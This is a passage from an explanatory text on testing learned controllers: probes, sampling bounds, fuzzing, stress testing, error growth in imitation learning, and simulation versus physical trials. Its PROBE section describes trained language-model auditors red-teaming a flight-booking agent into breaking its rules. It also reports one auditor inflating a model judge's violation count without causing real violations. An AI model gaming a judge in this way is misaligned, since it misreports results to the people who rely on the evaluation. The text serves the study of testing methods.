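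These two premises are enough for a claim about empty roads at 20 m/s. A claim about long gaps in general also requires g to behave similarly on nearby inputs. It does here, still braking at 1.8 m/s² at 190 m, but the tester can learn this only from further probes or a bound on how fast the action can change. Real policies can be sensitive to the details of a change. Zhang and colleagues tested two versions of the camera shift, and the success rate of one leading policy, π0.5, differed by 36 percentage points between them.

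g copes badly with only some unfamiliar inputs. It responds as expected to the other three probes at the start of this section, because only long gaps trigger its fault. The policies in Zhang and colleagues' results also handled some types of change better than others. HiMem-WAM lost 13 percentage points when the camera or its signal changed and 40 when the target or destination moved, while DiT4DiT lost 50 and 27 respectively. The types of change ranked in a broadly similar order of difficulty across the 14 policies, so results from other policies can suggest what to test, but they can't replace testing the policy itself.

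The last premise is much easier to support when the engineer knows how the model extrapolates. A tester can read the last comparison in a decision tree and know what the tree will do at every larger gap. Nobody yet has a comparable rule that always holds for deep networks with image inputs.

### Do failures on infeasible inputs matter?

A common objection to infeasible probes is that the controller will never receive such inputs. Cars can't overlap, so a policy that accelerates at a gap of −0.5 m does no harm. Witty and colleagues similarly say that nobody should expect an agent to play their game well when its screen shows random pixels. Making a policy behave sensibly on impossible inputs also takes effort that could go into situations that will occur.

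The policy receives sensor readings, and a faulty sensor can report values that cannot occur on the road. A distance sensor that reads 0.8 m short will report −0.5 m when the true gap is 0.3 m. A sensor that returns zero when it loses its signal will report a gap of 0 m at motorway speed, and the Intelligent Driver Model then divides by zero. Ziomek and colleagues describe a robot arm whose camera reports a brightness above anything in training, which could cause a network to send extreme voltages to the motors.

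Sensor faults can severely impair current policies. When Zhang and colleagues added noise to the camera signal partway through a task, the Fast-WAM policy's success rate fell from 43.4 to 0.3 per cent. Such noise is a plausible fault, so the objection that designed inputs are unrealistic doesn't apply here.

An infeasible input is worth testing only if a known fault could produce it. A faulty distance sensor, for example, might return zero, a frozen value, random noise or readings with a constant offset. A reading that shows the car ahead reversing at 80 m/s is not worth testing unless some fault could cause it. The tester also has to decide how the controller should respond. Braking hard on a motorway whenever the sensor drops out could cause a crash, so it might be better to slow gently and alert the driver. Many systems check readings before they reach the policy and replace the impossible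 ones. In that case, the tester should test the check and the policy together, because the policy will never receive those impossible values in use.

Some sensor faults produce readings that are feasible but wrong. If the sensor sticks at 200 m while a car is 10 m ahead, the policy receives the same input as on an empty road, where accelerating is the correct response. Probing the policy cannot expose this danger. The system needs a second sensor or a record of earlier readings to detect the fault.

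## What passing a hand-picked set shows

Suppose a tester writes 300 probes for the car-following policy, covering ordinary driving, edge cases and unfamiliar inputs, and the policy passes them all. The tester then knows that the policy acts acceptably on those 300 inputs. If the 300 situations were a random sample of real traffic, the tester could also conclude with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate on the road is below 1 per cent, but hand-picked probes don't support any such estimate.

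### Where the 1 per cent comes from

Let p be the share of situations in which the policy fails. If the tester draws n situations independently and at random, the chance of seeing no failure is (1 − p)^n. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of p at which this chance drops to 5 per cent:

`(1 − p)^n = 0.05,   so   p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n`

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. With 300 draws and no failures, the bound is 1 per cent. The approximation is too high for small samples. For example, the robot arm stopped in all nine of its attempts, for which 3/n gives 33 per cent and the exact formula gives 28 per cent.

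The same equation gives the number of draws needed to see an event of probability p at least once with confidence c:

`n = log(1 − c) / log(1 − p)`

Tappler, Cano and colleagues (2022), in *Search-Based Testing of Reinforcement Learning*, use a formula to decide how many times to repeat an action whose outcome is random. At 95 per cent confidence, the formula gives 299 draws for a failure rate of 1 per cent and about three million for a rate of one in a million.

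The bound applies only to the distribution from which the tester sampled. If the tester draws gaps and speeds evenly from their ranges, a gap of 5 m at 30 m/s is as common in the test as one of 60 m at the same speed. A bound on failures in that test may be far from the failure rate in traffic. The draws must also be independent, and frames from the same journey are not independent.

Hand-picked probes are not sampled from any distribution, so the share that a policy passes does not estimate how often it will fail on the road. We planted a fault that makes the car coast when it is close to its leader and closing fast, and the faulty policy still passed all of the first eight car-following probes. A tester could vary those eight inputs slightly to produce 300 probes, and the policy would pass every one. Its failure rate on the road would depend on how often drivers come up fast behind another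 car, and the probes contain no information about that. Conversely, a policy that fails 30 of 300 very hard probes may fail much less often in ordinary traffic.

A tester can combine designed situations with random draws. The failure rate on the road is a weighted sum, like the held-out error:

`failure rate = p_1·f_1 + p_2·f_2 + … + p_K·f_K`

Here p_k is the share of driving in situation k, and f_k is the policy's failure rate there. Suppose fast approaches make up 0.1 per cent of driving, and the policy passes all 300 tests drawn at random from them. Then f_k is at most about 1 per cent, and fast approaches add at most about 0.001 percentage points to the overall failure rate. This calculation requires shares taken from real traffic and random draws within each situation.

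One failure is enough to refute a claim that the policy always behaves correctly. For example, if the policy brakes at 2 m/s² on an empty road at 20 m/s, that refutes the claim that it never brakes without a reason. The failure counts only if the claim covers the input and the test's expected response is correct.

### Faults nobody thought of

People write probes for the faults they can imagine. A developer who never thought of cars cutting in may leave them out of both the training data and the probes, and the test then won't reveal that gap in the training.

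A study of language models shows how large this blind spot can be. In *PROBE* (Mishra, Sharma and colleagues, October 2026), the system under test was a language model that helps customers book flights by calling software tools. It had to follow 20 rules, such as quoting prices only in US dollars and getting the customer's confirmation before booking. The researchers trained smaller language models, called auditors, to play the customer and provoke violations. Each violation earned a reward, but repeated violations of the same rule soon stopped counting. Fixed programs then checked the record of 50 conversations for each kind of tester:

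| Tester | Rules found broken, out of 20 |
|---|---|
| Scripted customer | 1 |
| Untrained auditor | 7 |
| Untrained auditor given examples | 9 |
| Best trained auditors | 11 |
| Scripted customer with an expert answer key | 11 |
| Simulated customer who only wants to book a trip | 12 |

The trained auditors found eleven times as many broken rules as the script. The gap closed when an expert wrote a script for each rule already knowing what would trigger a violation, which testers normally don't know. A fixed script could therefore expose these faults once its writer knew where they were, although it still produced fewer violations than the auditors did.

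The last row weakens the case for training an auditor. An untrained simulated customer that was only trying to complete a booking did at least as well. Its lead of one rule is no larger than the variation between samples, since one trained auditor found 11, 12 and 11 broken rules in three sets of 50 conversations. The script may have done poorly partly because it could not respond to what the booking system wrote.

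Some of the remaining rules passed because nothing tested them. Over 90 per cent of the booking system's tool calls were flight searches. In one conversation an auditor kept asking for eight seats, but the system never called the booking tool, so it could not break the limit on passengers per booking. A controller's pass can be similarly uninformative. For example, a car that always brakes hard passes every probe that sets only a minimum for braking.

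Automated testers also exploit mistakes in the expected responses. During training, another language model judged whether four of the rules had been broken, and its verdicts matched human annotators' only 40 per cent of the time. As one tester trained, the judge's count of actions without confirmation rose from 133 to 302, but a program that checked for changes to bookings without confirmation found none. Mishra and colleagues therefore rescored all the testers with fixed programs, and the table shows those scores.

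### Random sampling and search

Several methods find test situations for controllers without a person having to think of each one. Most run in closed loop, meaning that the method chooses a starting situation or a series of disturbances, and the policy then acts until it succeeds or fails.

| Method | How it chooses situations | Best use | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-picking | A person thinks of them | Checking known dangers | Faults nobody imagined |
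| Random sampling | Draws them from a chosen distribution | Estimating a failure rate | Rare failures |
| Fuzzing | Alters earlier situations that went badly | Collecting many failures | Failures unlike those already found |
| Adaptive stress testing | Seeks the likeliest disturbances that end in failure | Finding out how a system fails | Disturbances outside the chosen set |
| RoCUS | Samples likely situations that produce a named behaviour | Learning a controller's habits | Behaviours nobody names |

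Fuzzing starts from a pool of random situations. The fuzzer picks one, favouring those where a small change has a large effect on the policy's reward. It then alters the situation slightly and runs the policy. If the reward falls, the fuzzer adds the altered situation to the pool, so the search moves towards situations where the policy does badly. MDPFuzz, a fuzzer from 2022, also keeps situations that lead to unfamiliar sequences of states.

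*Policy Testing with MDPFuzz (Replicability Study)* (Mazouni and Gotlieb, 2024) compared MDPFuzz with random sampling and with a simpler fuzzer that does not seek unfamiliar states, on seven tasks with 5,000 tests each. Both fuzzers found more failures than random sampling in six tasks. The simpler fuzzer always found at least as many as MDPFuzz, and found 175 per cent more in an aircraft collision-avoidance task with four inputs. Seeking unfamiliar states therefore did not help, contrary to the original results, and in most tasks it took more time than running the tests.

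In the seventh task, landing a simulated spacecraft, only the two components of the initial push varied, and all three methods did equally well. The researchers tried four million evenly spaced pushes to map the failures, and about 0.5 per cent failed. At that rate, 300 random tests have a 22 per cent chance of finding none. The failures were clustered, which should have favoured the fuzzers, so the fuzzers' lack of an advantage is a weakness. In two other tasks, random sampling seemed to find more varied failures, while the fuzzers concentrated on a few groups.

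PROBE's elevenfold difference is unlikely to apply to controllers with a few numerical inputs. A tester can set a gap or a speed directly, without steering a conversation towards it, and can cover two or three inputs with a grid. Mazouni and Gotlieb compared search with random sampling, so their results give no ratio between search and hand-picked probes. A search guided by the policy's own behaviour still usually finds more failures in these controllers than one that ignores it.

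Tappler and colleagues search for dangerous starting points instead. In the video game Super Mario Bros., their program searches for a route through a level and backs up whenever the character dies. The places where it backed up mark boundary states, from which one wrong move can make death certain. When trained agents took over at those states, they died in 10 to 38 per cent of the tests, depending on which moves were available to them. Starting a little before or after the boundary exposed further failures. *A Search-Based Testing Approach for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) notes that the method depends on the one route it finds, and that a complex environment may contain other dangers away from that route.

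### The likeliest way to fail

Adaptive stress testing looks for the most probable series of disturbances a_0, a_1 and so on that makes the system fail:

`maximise   p(a_0) · p(a_1) · … · p(a_(t−1)),   provided that the run ends in failure`

A reinforcement learning program searches for disturbances that cause a failure. It receives a small penalty for each unlikely disturbance and a large one if the run ends without a failure.

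*Validation of Image-Based Neural Network Controllers through Adaptive Stress Testing* (Julian, Lee and Kochenderfer, 2020) tests a network that steers a taxiing aircraft in a flight simulator. Once a second, the network receives a tiny greyscale image of the taxiway and sets the rudder. In 400 random runs, the aircraft was never more than about 1 m from the centre line after 20 seconds. By the 3/n rule, the failure rate in those conditions is below 0.75 per cent.

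The researchers then let the search alter the images. At each step, a verification program calculated the change that would push the rudder furthest left or right without changing any pixel by more than a set limit, and the search chose the direction. On a brightness scale from 0 to 1, the search found no failure with a limit of 0.027, but with 0.028 it could move the aircraft more than 10 m off centre. With 0.04, pushing left at every step was enough to cause a failure. With 0.035 it wasn't, but the search caused one by turning the aircraft right first, then sharply left.

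The successful runs crossed the centre line in a gap between its painted dashes. When the researchers replayed the disturbances from other starting points, only the runs that crossed in a gap reached the edge of the taxiway. A tester can therefore probe this specific situation, for example with worn paint.

"Likeliest" here relies on Julian and colleagues' assumption that a disturbance's probability depends only on its largest pixel change. But a pattern calculated to fool the network is much rarer than a random pattern of the same size. When they instead used the most harmful of 5,000 random patterns at each step, with a limit of 0.035, the aircraft never went more than 5 m off centre. The search found a real weakness, but we cannot use its probabilities to estimate how often an aircraft would leave the taxiway.

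### Sampling a behaviour with RoCUS

RoCUS, the method that Zhou and colleagues developed to find representative cases, can look for any measurable behaviour, including ones that are not failures. The tester supplies a distribution of situations and names a behaviour, such as jerky motion. RoCUS then samples situations in proportion to

`(probability of the situation) × (how closely the behaviour matches the target)`

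The target may be a particular value, such as a journey of one hour, or as much of the behaviour as possible. RoCUS draws the samples by repeatedly making a small random change to the current situation and running the controller. It tends to accept changes that raise the product and reject those that lower it.

A simpler method is to run many random situations and keep the most extreme ones. The selected cases hardly show the behaviour if there are too few runs, and they all resemble the most extreme one if there are too many. RoCUS controls this trade-off with a setting that is roughly the share of ordinary situations that should count as a match.

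The researchers used RoCUS to search for situations in which a cloned policy steers a simulated robot around obstacles in nearly a straight line. Most of the sampled paths passed to the left of the obstacles, and repeated searches gave the same result. The network's design treats left and right alike, so the bias must have come from the data or the training. The robot also kept very close to obstacles, because the demonstrations did. The researchers had not searched for either behaviour, but a tester still has to name some behaviour to search for, and the samples are only as representative as the distribution the tester supplies.

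### Crashes that no driver could avoid

A search rewarded for causing crashes may create ones that no policy could avoid. Suppose it makes another car stop instantly 15 m ahead of the tested car, which is travelling at 20 m/s. Braking at 9 m/s², the tested car needs 22 m to stop, so every policy crashes unless it can steer clear. If the other car is 30 m ahead, braking at 6.7 m/s² is enough, so a crash reveals a fault in the policy.

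Ruan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ScenePilot*, separate these cases with two scores, which they calculate at every moment while a learned program drives the other car:

1. The physical score compares the space between the cars with the space they would need if both braked as hard as possible. It also allows for how far they could move apart sideways before impact. A negative score means that no braking or steering can prevent the crash.
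2. The risk score comes from a small network that learns, from the crashes so far, how likely the tested policy is to crash.

The program learns to raise the risk score while keeping the physical score above a threshold. At any step where the physical score is below the threshold or about to fall below it, the program is trained only to restore that score.

In eight types of simulated traffic situation, three learned driving policies crashed in 89 per cent of the runs the search produced, compared with 83 per cent for the next best method. In right turns, the crash rate was 91 per cent when the search used both a physical score and a risk score, 74 per cent with only the physical score and 12 per cent with only the risk score. These percentages measure how well the search works, not how often the policies crash in normal traffic. They also depend on the driver. In left turns across traffic,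 the simulator's own autopilot crashed in only 11 per cent of runs.

"Avoidable" is defined broadly here. The physical score assumes instant reactions, but a car moving at 20 m/s travels another 10 m if it responds half a second late. The three policies also received only four inputs: the distance to the next point on the route, the speed, the turning rate, and whether there was a vehicle in front. If a car approaching from the side changes none of these, no policy with the same inputs could respond to it, and the crash would be due to the choice of sensors.

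### Training on the probes

Once a test has exposed failures, the obvious next step is to train on them. Ruan and colleagues trained one of their driving policies on situations that ScenePilot had generated on eight routes for each type of situation. On two other routes, the policy's crash rate fell from 85 to 7 per cent. Those new routes had the same types of situation as the training routes, so the policy might still fail in a type that nobody had included.

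*Checking HATECHECK* (Luz de Araujo and Roth, 2022) tested this kind of transfer in language. HateCheck is a set of 3,728 short texts for testing networks that detect hate speech. It covers 29 functions, such as recognising a direct threat, grouped into 11 classes. The researchers trained networks on some of the texts, each time leaving out a different function or a whole class.

Accuracy rose sharply on new texts for the functions in the training data. It also rose on a function left out of training if related functions from the same class remained. When the whole class was missing, accuracy did not improve significantly, and performance on ordinary tweets got worse. This was partly because every HateCheck text with extra spaces between its letters is hateful, so the networks learned to treat the spacing as a sign of hate. For one harmless tweet, a scholarship request typed this way, the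 predicted probability of being harmless fell from 98 per cent to 1 per cent.

In the same researchers' CheckList study, one reading-comprehension network lost far more of its ordinary performance, with the share of ordinary questions it answered exactly right falling from 85 to 4 per cent. The methods that Luz de Araujo and Roth tried for judging whether a text is favourable averaged 86 on a combined score for the tests and the ordinary data when one function was missing from training. The average was 78 when a class was missing and 70 when one of CheckList's three types of test was missing.

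The probes kept out of training should therefore include whole classes. For car following, the developers could train on stopped cars and queues while someone else holds back the probes for cars cutting in and for sensor faults. They can also rotate which class is left out, as in the hate-speech study, to estimate how well the training carries over to situations nobody listed. Ordinary held-out error is still worth measuring after each round because it can reveal damage that the probes miss.

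If a developer changes the policy after seeing it fail a reserved probe, or uses the reserved set to choose between policies, those probes have become part of development. The tester then needs new ones, preferably written by someone who has not seen the old set.

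## From single responses to behaviour over time

A static probe ends as soon as the policy produces an action. In use, the action takes effect after a short delay and changes what the policy receives next. A policy can therefore behave badly over time even if each of its responses is sensible on its own.

### A delay outside the policy

Suppose a policy keeps a car in the middle of its lane. When the car is x metres from the centre line, the policy commands a sideways speed of k·x back towards it. With k = 2 per second, a car 0.3 m off centre should return at 0.6 m/s. The camera, computer and steering together take τ seconds to turn a position into a movement, so the car moves according to where it was τ seconds earlier:

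`rate of change of x(t) = −k · x(t − τ)`

If the delay is long enough, the car is still responding to its earlier position when it reaches the centre, and it overshoots. *Stability conditions for scalar delay differential equations with a nondelay term* (2016) gives the exact condition for the swings to die away:

`k·τ < π/2 ≈ 1.57`

The limit comes from the case where the car's side-to-side swings neither grow nor shrink, so that x(t) = cos(ωt). The left side of the equation is then −ω·sin(ωt), and the right side is −k·cos(ωt − ωτ). A cosine delayed by a quarter of a cycle is a sine, so the two sides are equal at every moment if ω = k and ωτ = π/2, which gives k·τ = π/2.

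There is also a lower limit. Haskovec (2020), in *Exponential decay for negative feedback loop with distributed delay*, shows that the return is steady, without any overshoot, if k·τ is at most 1/e, or about 0.37. For k = 2 per second, the possible results are:

| Delay τ (s) | k·τ | What the car does |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.18 | Up to 0.37 | Returns to the centre without overshooting |
| 0.5 | 1.0 | Swings, with each cycle about a fifth the size of the last |
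| 0.9 | 1.8 | Swings, with each cycle about 45 per cent larger than the last |

With a delay of 0.9 s, a swing of 0.1 m grows to 1 m in about 21 seconds. A static probe at 0.3 m produces the same 0.6 m/s command whatever the delay, because the delay is in the equipment around the policy. The tester can still get an early warning by measuring k with a sweep, timing the equipment to find τ, and multiplying the two. A real car also takes time to build up sideways speed, which usually makes the limit stricter.

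### Errors that grow

A cloned policy learns from states the expert visited. A small steering error can put the car in a position the expert never reached, where the policy has no examples and may make a larger error. The drone that repeated its own last command drifted off course this way.

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, put a limit on the damage. Let ε be the probability that the policy's action differs from the expert's, averaged over the states the expert visits in a task of T steps. If each step costs between 0 and 1, then

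`policy's expected cost ≤ expert's expected cost + T²·ε`

The square appears because the policy has T chances to make its first mistake, and that mistake can spoil up to T steps. Suppose ε is 0.001 and the policy acts ten times a second. In a 10-second task, the extra cost is at most 10 out of a possible 100. In a 100-second task the bound is 1,000, which is the highest possible cost, so it no longer guarantees anything.

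Some tasks do show this quadratic growth. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, describe a program that predicts each item in a sequence from the one before. When the program receives its own previous output instead of the true item, one error can make the following outputs wrong until another error cancels it. If the program is wrong 1 per cent of the time when given the true item, their formula gives about 29 mistakes in 100 steps.

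They also proved a gentler bound of u·T·ε on the extra cost. The factor u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over afterwards, so it is small when the expert can recover quickly. With u = 5, the extra cost in the 100-second task is at most 5. However, ε must be the error on the states the policy itself reaches, which an ordinary held-out set does not measure. DAgger, which Lee later used on the drone, comes from the same paper and aims to reduce that error.

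Both bounds are of little use for steering or acceleration, because ε counts any difference from the expert as a mistake. A network that is wrong by 0.05 m/s² on average differs from the expert on almost every frame, so its ε is close to 1. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, showed that small errors of this kind can grow exponentially, even under conditions that seem favourable:

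- The expert's actions change smoothly with the state and involve no randomness.
- The effects of any disturbance fade exponentially, both under the expert's control and with no control at all.
- The learner has only the expert's demonstrations and does not know exactly how the system responds to actions.
- The learned policy is smooth and has no memory, and any randomness in its actions is the same in every state.

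They constructed a family of problems that meet these conditions. For any learning method, at least one problem in the family gives

`error in use ≥ C · 1.05^H · (error achievable on the expert's states)`

where H is the number of steps and C is a constant. The factor 1.05^H is about 130 after 100 steps. The growth stops at a ceiling that depends on how smooth the policy is.

The proof uses two systems that look identical in the demonstrations. Suppose the system deviates by a small amount e in a direction that the demonstrations never show, and the policy responds with a·e. For one choice of the construction's settings, a policy that copies the expert in every other direction changes the deviation as follows:

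`first system: next deviation = (1.4 + a)·e`

`second system: next deviation = (a − 0.9)·e`

The first system's expert uses a = −1.4 and the second's uses a = 0.9, so each removes the deviation in one step. In the wrong system, either value makes the deviation 2.3 times as large at every step. The best compromise, a = −0.25, still multiplies the deviation by 1.15 at each step in both systems, or by about 16 over 20 steps. Doing nothing would be safe in both systems but would not copy the expert.

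Every value of *a* has the same held-out error, because the deviation never occurs in the demonstrations. When Simchowitz and colleagues simulated a system of this type, the error in use rose during training while the held-out error fell. Random commands did better than any of the learned policies. A static probe with a small deviation would reveal *a*, but the tester would need to know which system the policy controls to judge that value.

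This is a worst case, and errors grow more slowly in many real systems. Simchowitz and colleagues also proved that plain behaviour cloning avoids exponential growth if the demonstrations are spread widely and smoothly enough around the expert's usual path. But if the system is unstable without control, they found problems where the error grows as 2^H for every method that learns from demonstrations alone, even if the policy has a memory.

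*Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues, 2025) analyses two remedies. If the system is stable by itself, the policy can use action chunking, which means choosing several actions from one observation and carrying them out before taking another. If the system is not stable by itself, adding noise to the expert's actions during the demonstrations produces examples of how the expert recovers.

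More recent experiments suggest that chunking helps partly because the policy acts on older observations. Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues compared policies on 90 simulated robot tasks in *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (2026). Policies that chose one action at a time from the latest observation succeeded 69 per cent of the time, compared with 89 per cent for chunking and 94 per cent for choosing one action at a time from an older observation.

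Delay helped these robots but harmed the car in the lane example. The robot policies had learned which action would be right several steps after the observation, whereas the lane-keeping policy treats an old position as the current one. An older observation also predates some of the accumulated errors. But delay does not explain all of chunking's benefit. In the harder task of hanging up a tool, chunking succeeded 75 per cent of the time and the delayed policy 52 per cent.

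### Memory and hysteresis

A thermostat may turn the heating on when the room cools to 19 °C and off when it warms to 21 °C. At 20 °C, the heating is on if the room is warming from 19 °C and off if it is cooling from 21 °C. Engineers call this dependence on the past hysteresis. The thermostat is deliberately designed this way because, with a single threshold at 20 °C, the boiler would switch on and off rapidly whenever the reading wavered around it.

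The correct response to a probe of 20 °C therefore depends on what came before, so the tester must specify it. The tester can set the thermostat's memory to "on" for one probe and "off" for another, or feed it readings that rise from 18 to 22 °C and then fall again. In the second test, the heating switches off at 21 °C on the way up and on at 19 °C on the way down, provided the thermostat keeps its memory between readings. If the tester resets the memory to "off" before each reading, both directions give a threshold of 19 °C and the hysteresis disappears.

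A neural network's memory may consist of thousands of numbers with no individual meaning, so the tester cannot simply write in "has just braked". Replaying a history is safer:

1. Start the memory as it starts in normal use, and feed in a sequence of inputs that leads up to the situation.
2. Save a copy of the memory.
3. Give the policy the probe and record its action.
4. Restore the saved copy before the next probe.

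The history should come from the policy's own driving where possible, because another driver's could leave the memory in a state that the policy would never reach by itself. It must also be long enough, which for Lichtlé and colleagues' policy means half a second, because that policy takes in nothing older. For a network with no fixed limit, the tester can lengthen the history until the action stops changing, but the action may still depend on something earlier. For example, suppose a thermostat turns the heating on below 19 °C and off above 21 °C. If the room has stayed between those temperatures all day, whether the heating is on depends on what happened the day before.

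Clearing the simulated humanoid's memory for a single step changed its action only moderately. But when Guan and colleagues cleared it before every step, the robot failed all 21 walks within 1.3 seconds. It had completed 19 of them with its memory intact. The humanoid's network clearly relies on its memory, though another network might learn to walk without one.

Human demonstrations can also make the right action depend on the past. In a drawer-opening task, Lazzati and colleagues found that people paused at the handle for several steps before pulling. The scene barely changes during the pause, so the right action depends on how long the robot has already waited. A policy that uses only the latest observation can at best learn to pull with some probability at each step, and its held-out error rose sharply at this point. If a probe shows the gripper at the handle without specifying the history,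 either waiting or pulling should count as correct.

### The stunt-driving study

In *ManeuverGPT*, Azdam, Doma and Arab (2025) used language models to plan J-turns in a driving simulator. The models wrote a schedule of throttle, steering and braking commands and revised it after each attempt. A sedan finished within 10 degrees of a half-turn in 90.11 per cent of trials, and a sports coupe in 70.57 per cent. Chandra Shekar and colleagues tested a controller developed with this approach and report that every development trial started in the same way on dry asphalt.

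Their 1,152 simulated trials covered every combination of six quantities:

| Quantity varied | Values | Trials accepted (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Reverse speed at which steering starts, and heading change at which counter-steering starts | 6, 10, 14 or 18 m/s; 75, 90 or 105° | 0 to 56.2, depending on the pair |
| Weather | Clear, cloudy, fog, rain | 20.1, 20.1, 4.9, 22.6 |
| Wait before the manoeuvre | 0.5, 2.5, 4.5 or 6.5 s | 0 at 0.5 s, otherwise 17.0 to 27.1 |
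| Time of day | Day, night | 16.8, 17.0 |
| Running time after the manoeuvre | 0, 5 or 10 s | 16.7 to 17.2 |

They judged the trials by a rule that was not part of the controller's training objective. The car had to turn 180 degrees, give or take 10, while the controller was active. Throughout the controller's last half second, the car also had to be settled, which meant turning at no more than 20 degrees per second and sliding at an angle of no more than 15 degrees.

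Only 215 trials, or 18.7 per cent, met the first requirement. Of these, 20 failed the second requirement, to be settled, which left 195 accepted trials, or 16.9 per cent. About 71 points of the total fall of 73 percentage points came before the second requirement was applied, and less than 2 came from it. Chandra Shekar and colleagues attribute the larger part to the changed test conditions.

Those conditions include the controller's own switching thresholds, which changes in the road would not alter. Six of the twelve threshold pairs had no accepted trials, whatever the weather or the wait. The best pair passed 54 of its 96 trials. All 24 of its trials with the shortest wait failed, so it passed 54 of the other 72, or 75 per cent. If the trained thresholds were close to this pair, most of the fall came from changing the controller's settings and from the shortest wait.

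The effects of the physical conditions are also hard to interpret. After a wait of only 0.5 s, the car was probably still settling on its suspension after the simulator placed it in the scene, and a car on a real road would not start in quite that way. The fog trials began with the car already rolling at 0.49 m/s, so the fog may not have caused the low acceptance rate. The road was most slippery in rain, but acceptance was slightly higher than in clear weather.

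The time of day and the extra running time had almost no effect, as the researchers expected, so the 1,152 trials are closer to 192 different tests, each run six times. The percentage also depends on the values chosen for the grid, so 16.9 per cent does not estimate how often the controller would succeed on the road.

The acceptance rule affected the ranking of the settings more than the total. The simulation software's own score accepted any final heading within 25 degrees of a half-turn, even if the car got there by coasting after the controller had finished. By that score, the best pair was steering at 18 m/s and counter-steering at 105 degrees, with 54.2 per cent success. This pair never passed under the separate, stricter rule, because the car had typically turned only 158 degrees when the controller finished.

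### From static probe to physical trial

Testers can go from static probes to closed-loop simulation and then to physical trials:

| Test | What it adds | Its own source of error |
|---|---|---|
| Static probe | The exact action for a chosen input and memory | A wrong expected response, or an unrealistic input |
| Closed-loop simulation | The effects of delay, growing errors and changing memory | Wrong physics, sensors or delays in the simulator |
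| Physical trial | The real machine and surroundings | Few trials, mild conditions and imperfect measurements |

Static probes come first because they take little effort and a failure is easy to trace. If the lane-keeping policy steers away from the centre line, one probe reveals the sign error, and there is no reason to put the policy in a car.

A simulation is only as accurate as its model of the machine. If the simulator uses a delay of 0.5 s and the real delay is 0.9 s, the lane-keeping car will be stable in simulation but unstable on the road. The press simulation had a similar fault, since its stack of cases was much softer than the real one. Testers should measure delays and stiffness on the machine and repeat the simulation over the range of plausible values.

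Simulation also allows exact comparisons. Li (2026), in *When Is a Learned Command Adapter Worth It?*, returned a simulated four-legged robot to the same state before trying each alternative speed command. Choosing the best command in each state, with perfect hindsight, would have cut the mechanical work by 5.2 per cent. A real robot never returns to exactly the same state, so a tester would need many trials to detect a difference that small.

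Physical trials can reveal errors in the simulator. Chandra Shekar and colleagues recorded two J-turns by a Mini Cooper in an empty car park and compared them with the accepted simulated trials:

| Measurement | First real turn | Second real turn | Simulated average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heading change (°) | 179.3 | 170.7 | 181.6 |
| Peak turning rate (°/s) | 40 | 128 | 150 |
| Peak sideways acceleration (m/s²) | 1.6 | 4.9 | 17.0 |
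| Peak roll (°) | 2.6 | 1.9 | 0.25 |

The heading changes agree well. The real car's lower speed probably explains much of the difference in turning rate, but it cannot explain the differences in the last two rows. The simulated car's sideways acceleration of 17 m/s² is about twice what ordinary tyres can produce on dry asphalt. This stronger acceleration should have made it lean more than the real car, yet it leaned only about a tenth as much. The researchers suspect that the simulated suspension is too stiff. Results from this simulator may therefore hold on the road for tests based on heading, but would not for tests based on sideways force or roll.

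The researchers also report a close match in peak sideslip (the angle between the direction the car points and the direction it travels), at 88 degrees for the real car and 85 in simulation. They calculated the real car's angle from its heading, assuming that its direction of travel stayed constant, rather than measuring the angle directly. Under that assumption any half-turn passes through 90 degrees, so the match is weak evidence that the simulator is accurate.

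Two successful turns are compatible with a true failure rate of up to 78 per cent. For safety, the researchers chose a low reverse speed of about 6 m/s, at which the simulator predicted the turn could succeed. Trials run only where a simulator predicts success can show where it is too optimistic, but not where it is too pessimistic.

When a physical trial fails, the tester can restore the frozen policy's memory and replay the recorded inputs to it. If one action is clearly wrong, the input and history that led to it become a new static probe. If every action seems reasonable, the tester can check for a delay, a fault in the machine or a build-up of small errors, and adjust the simulator until it reproduces the failure.
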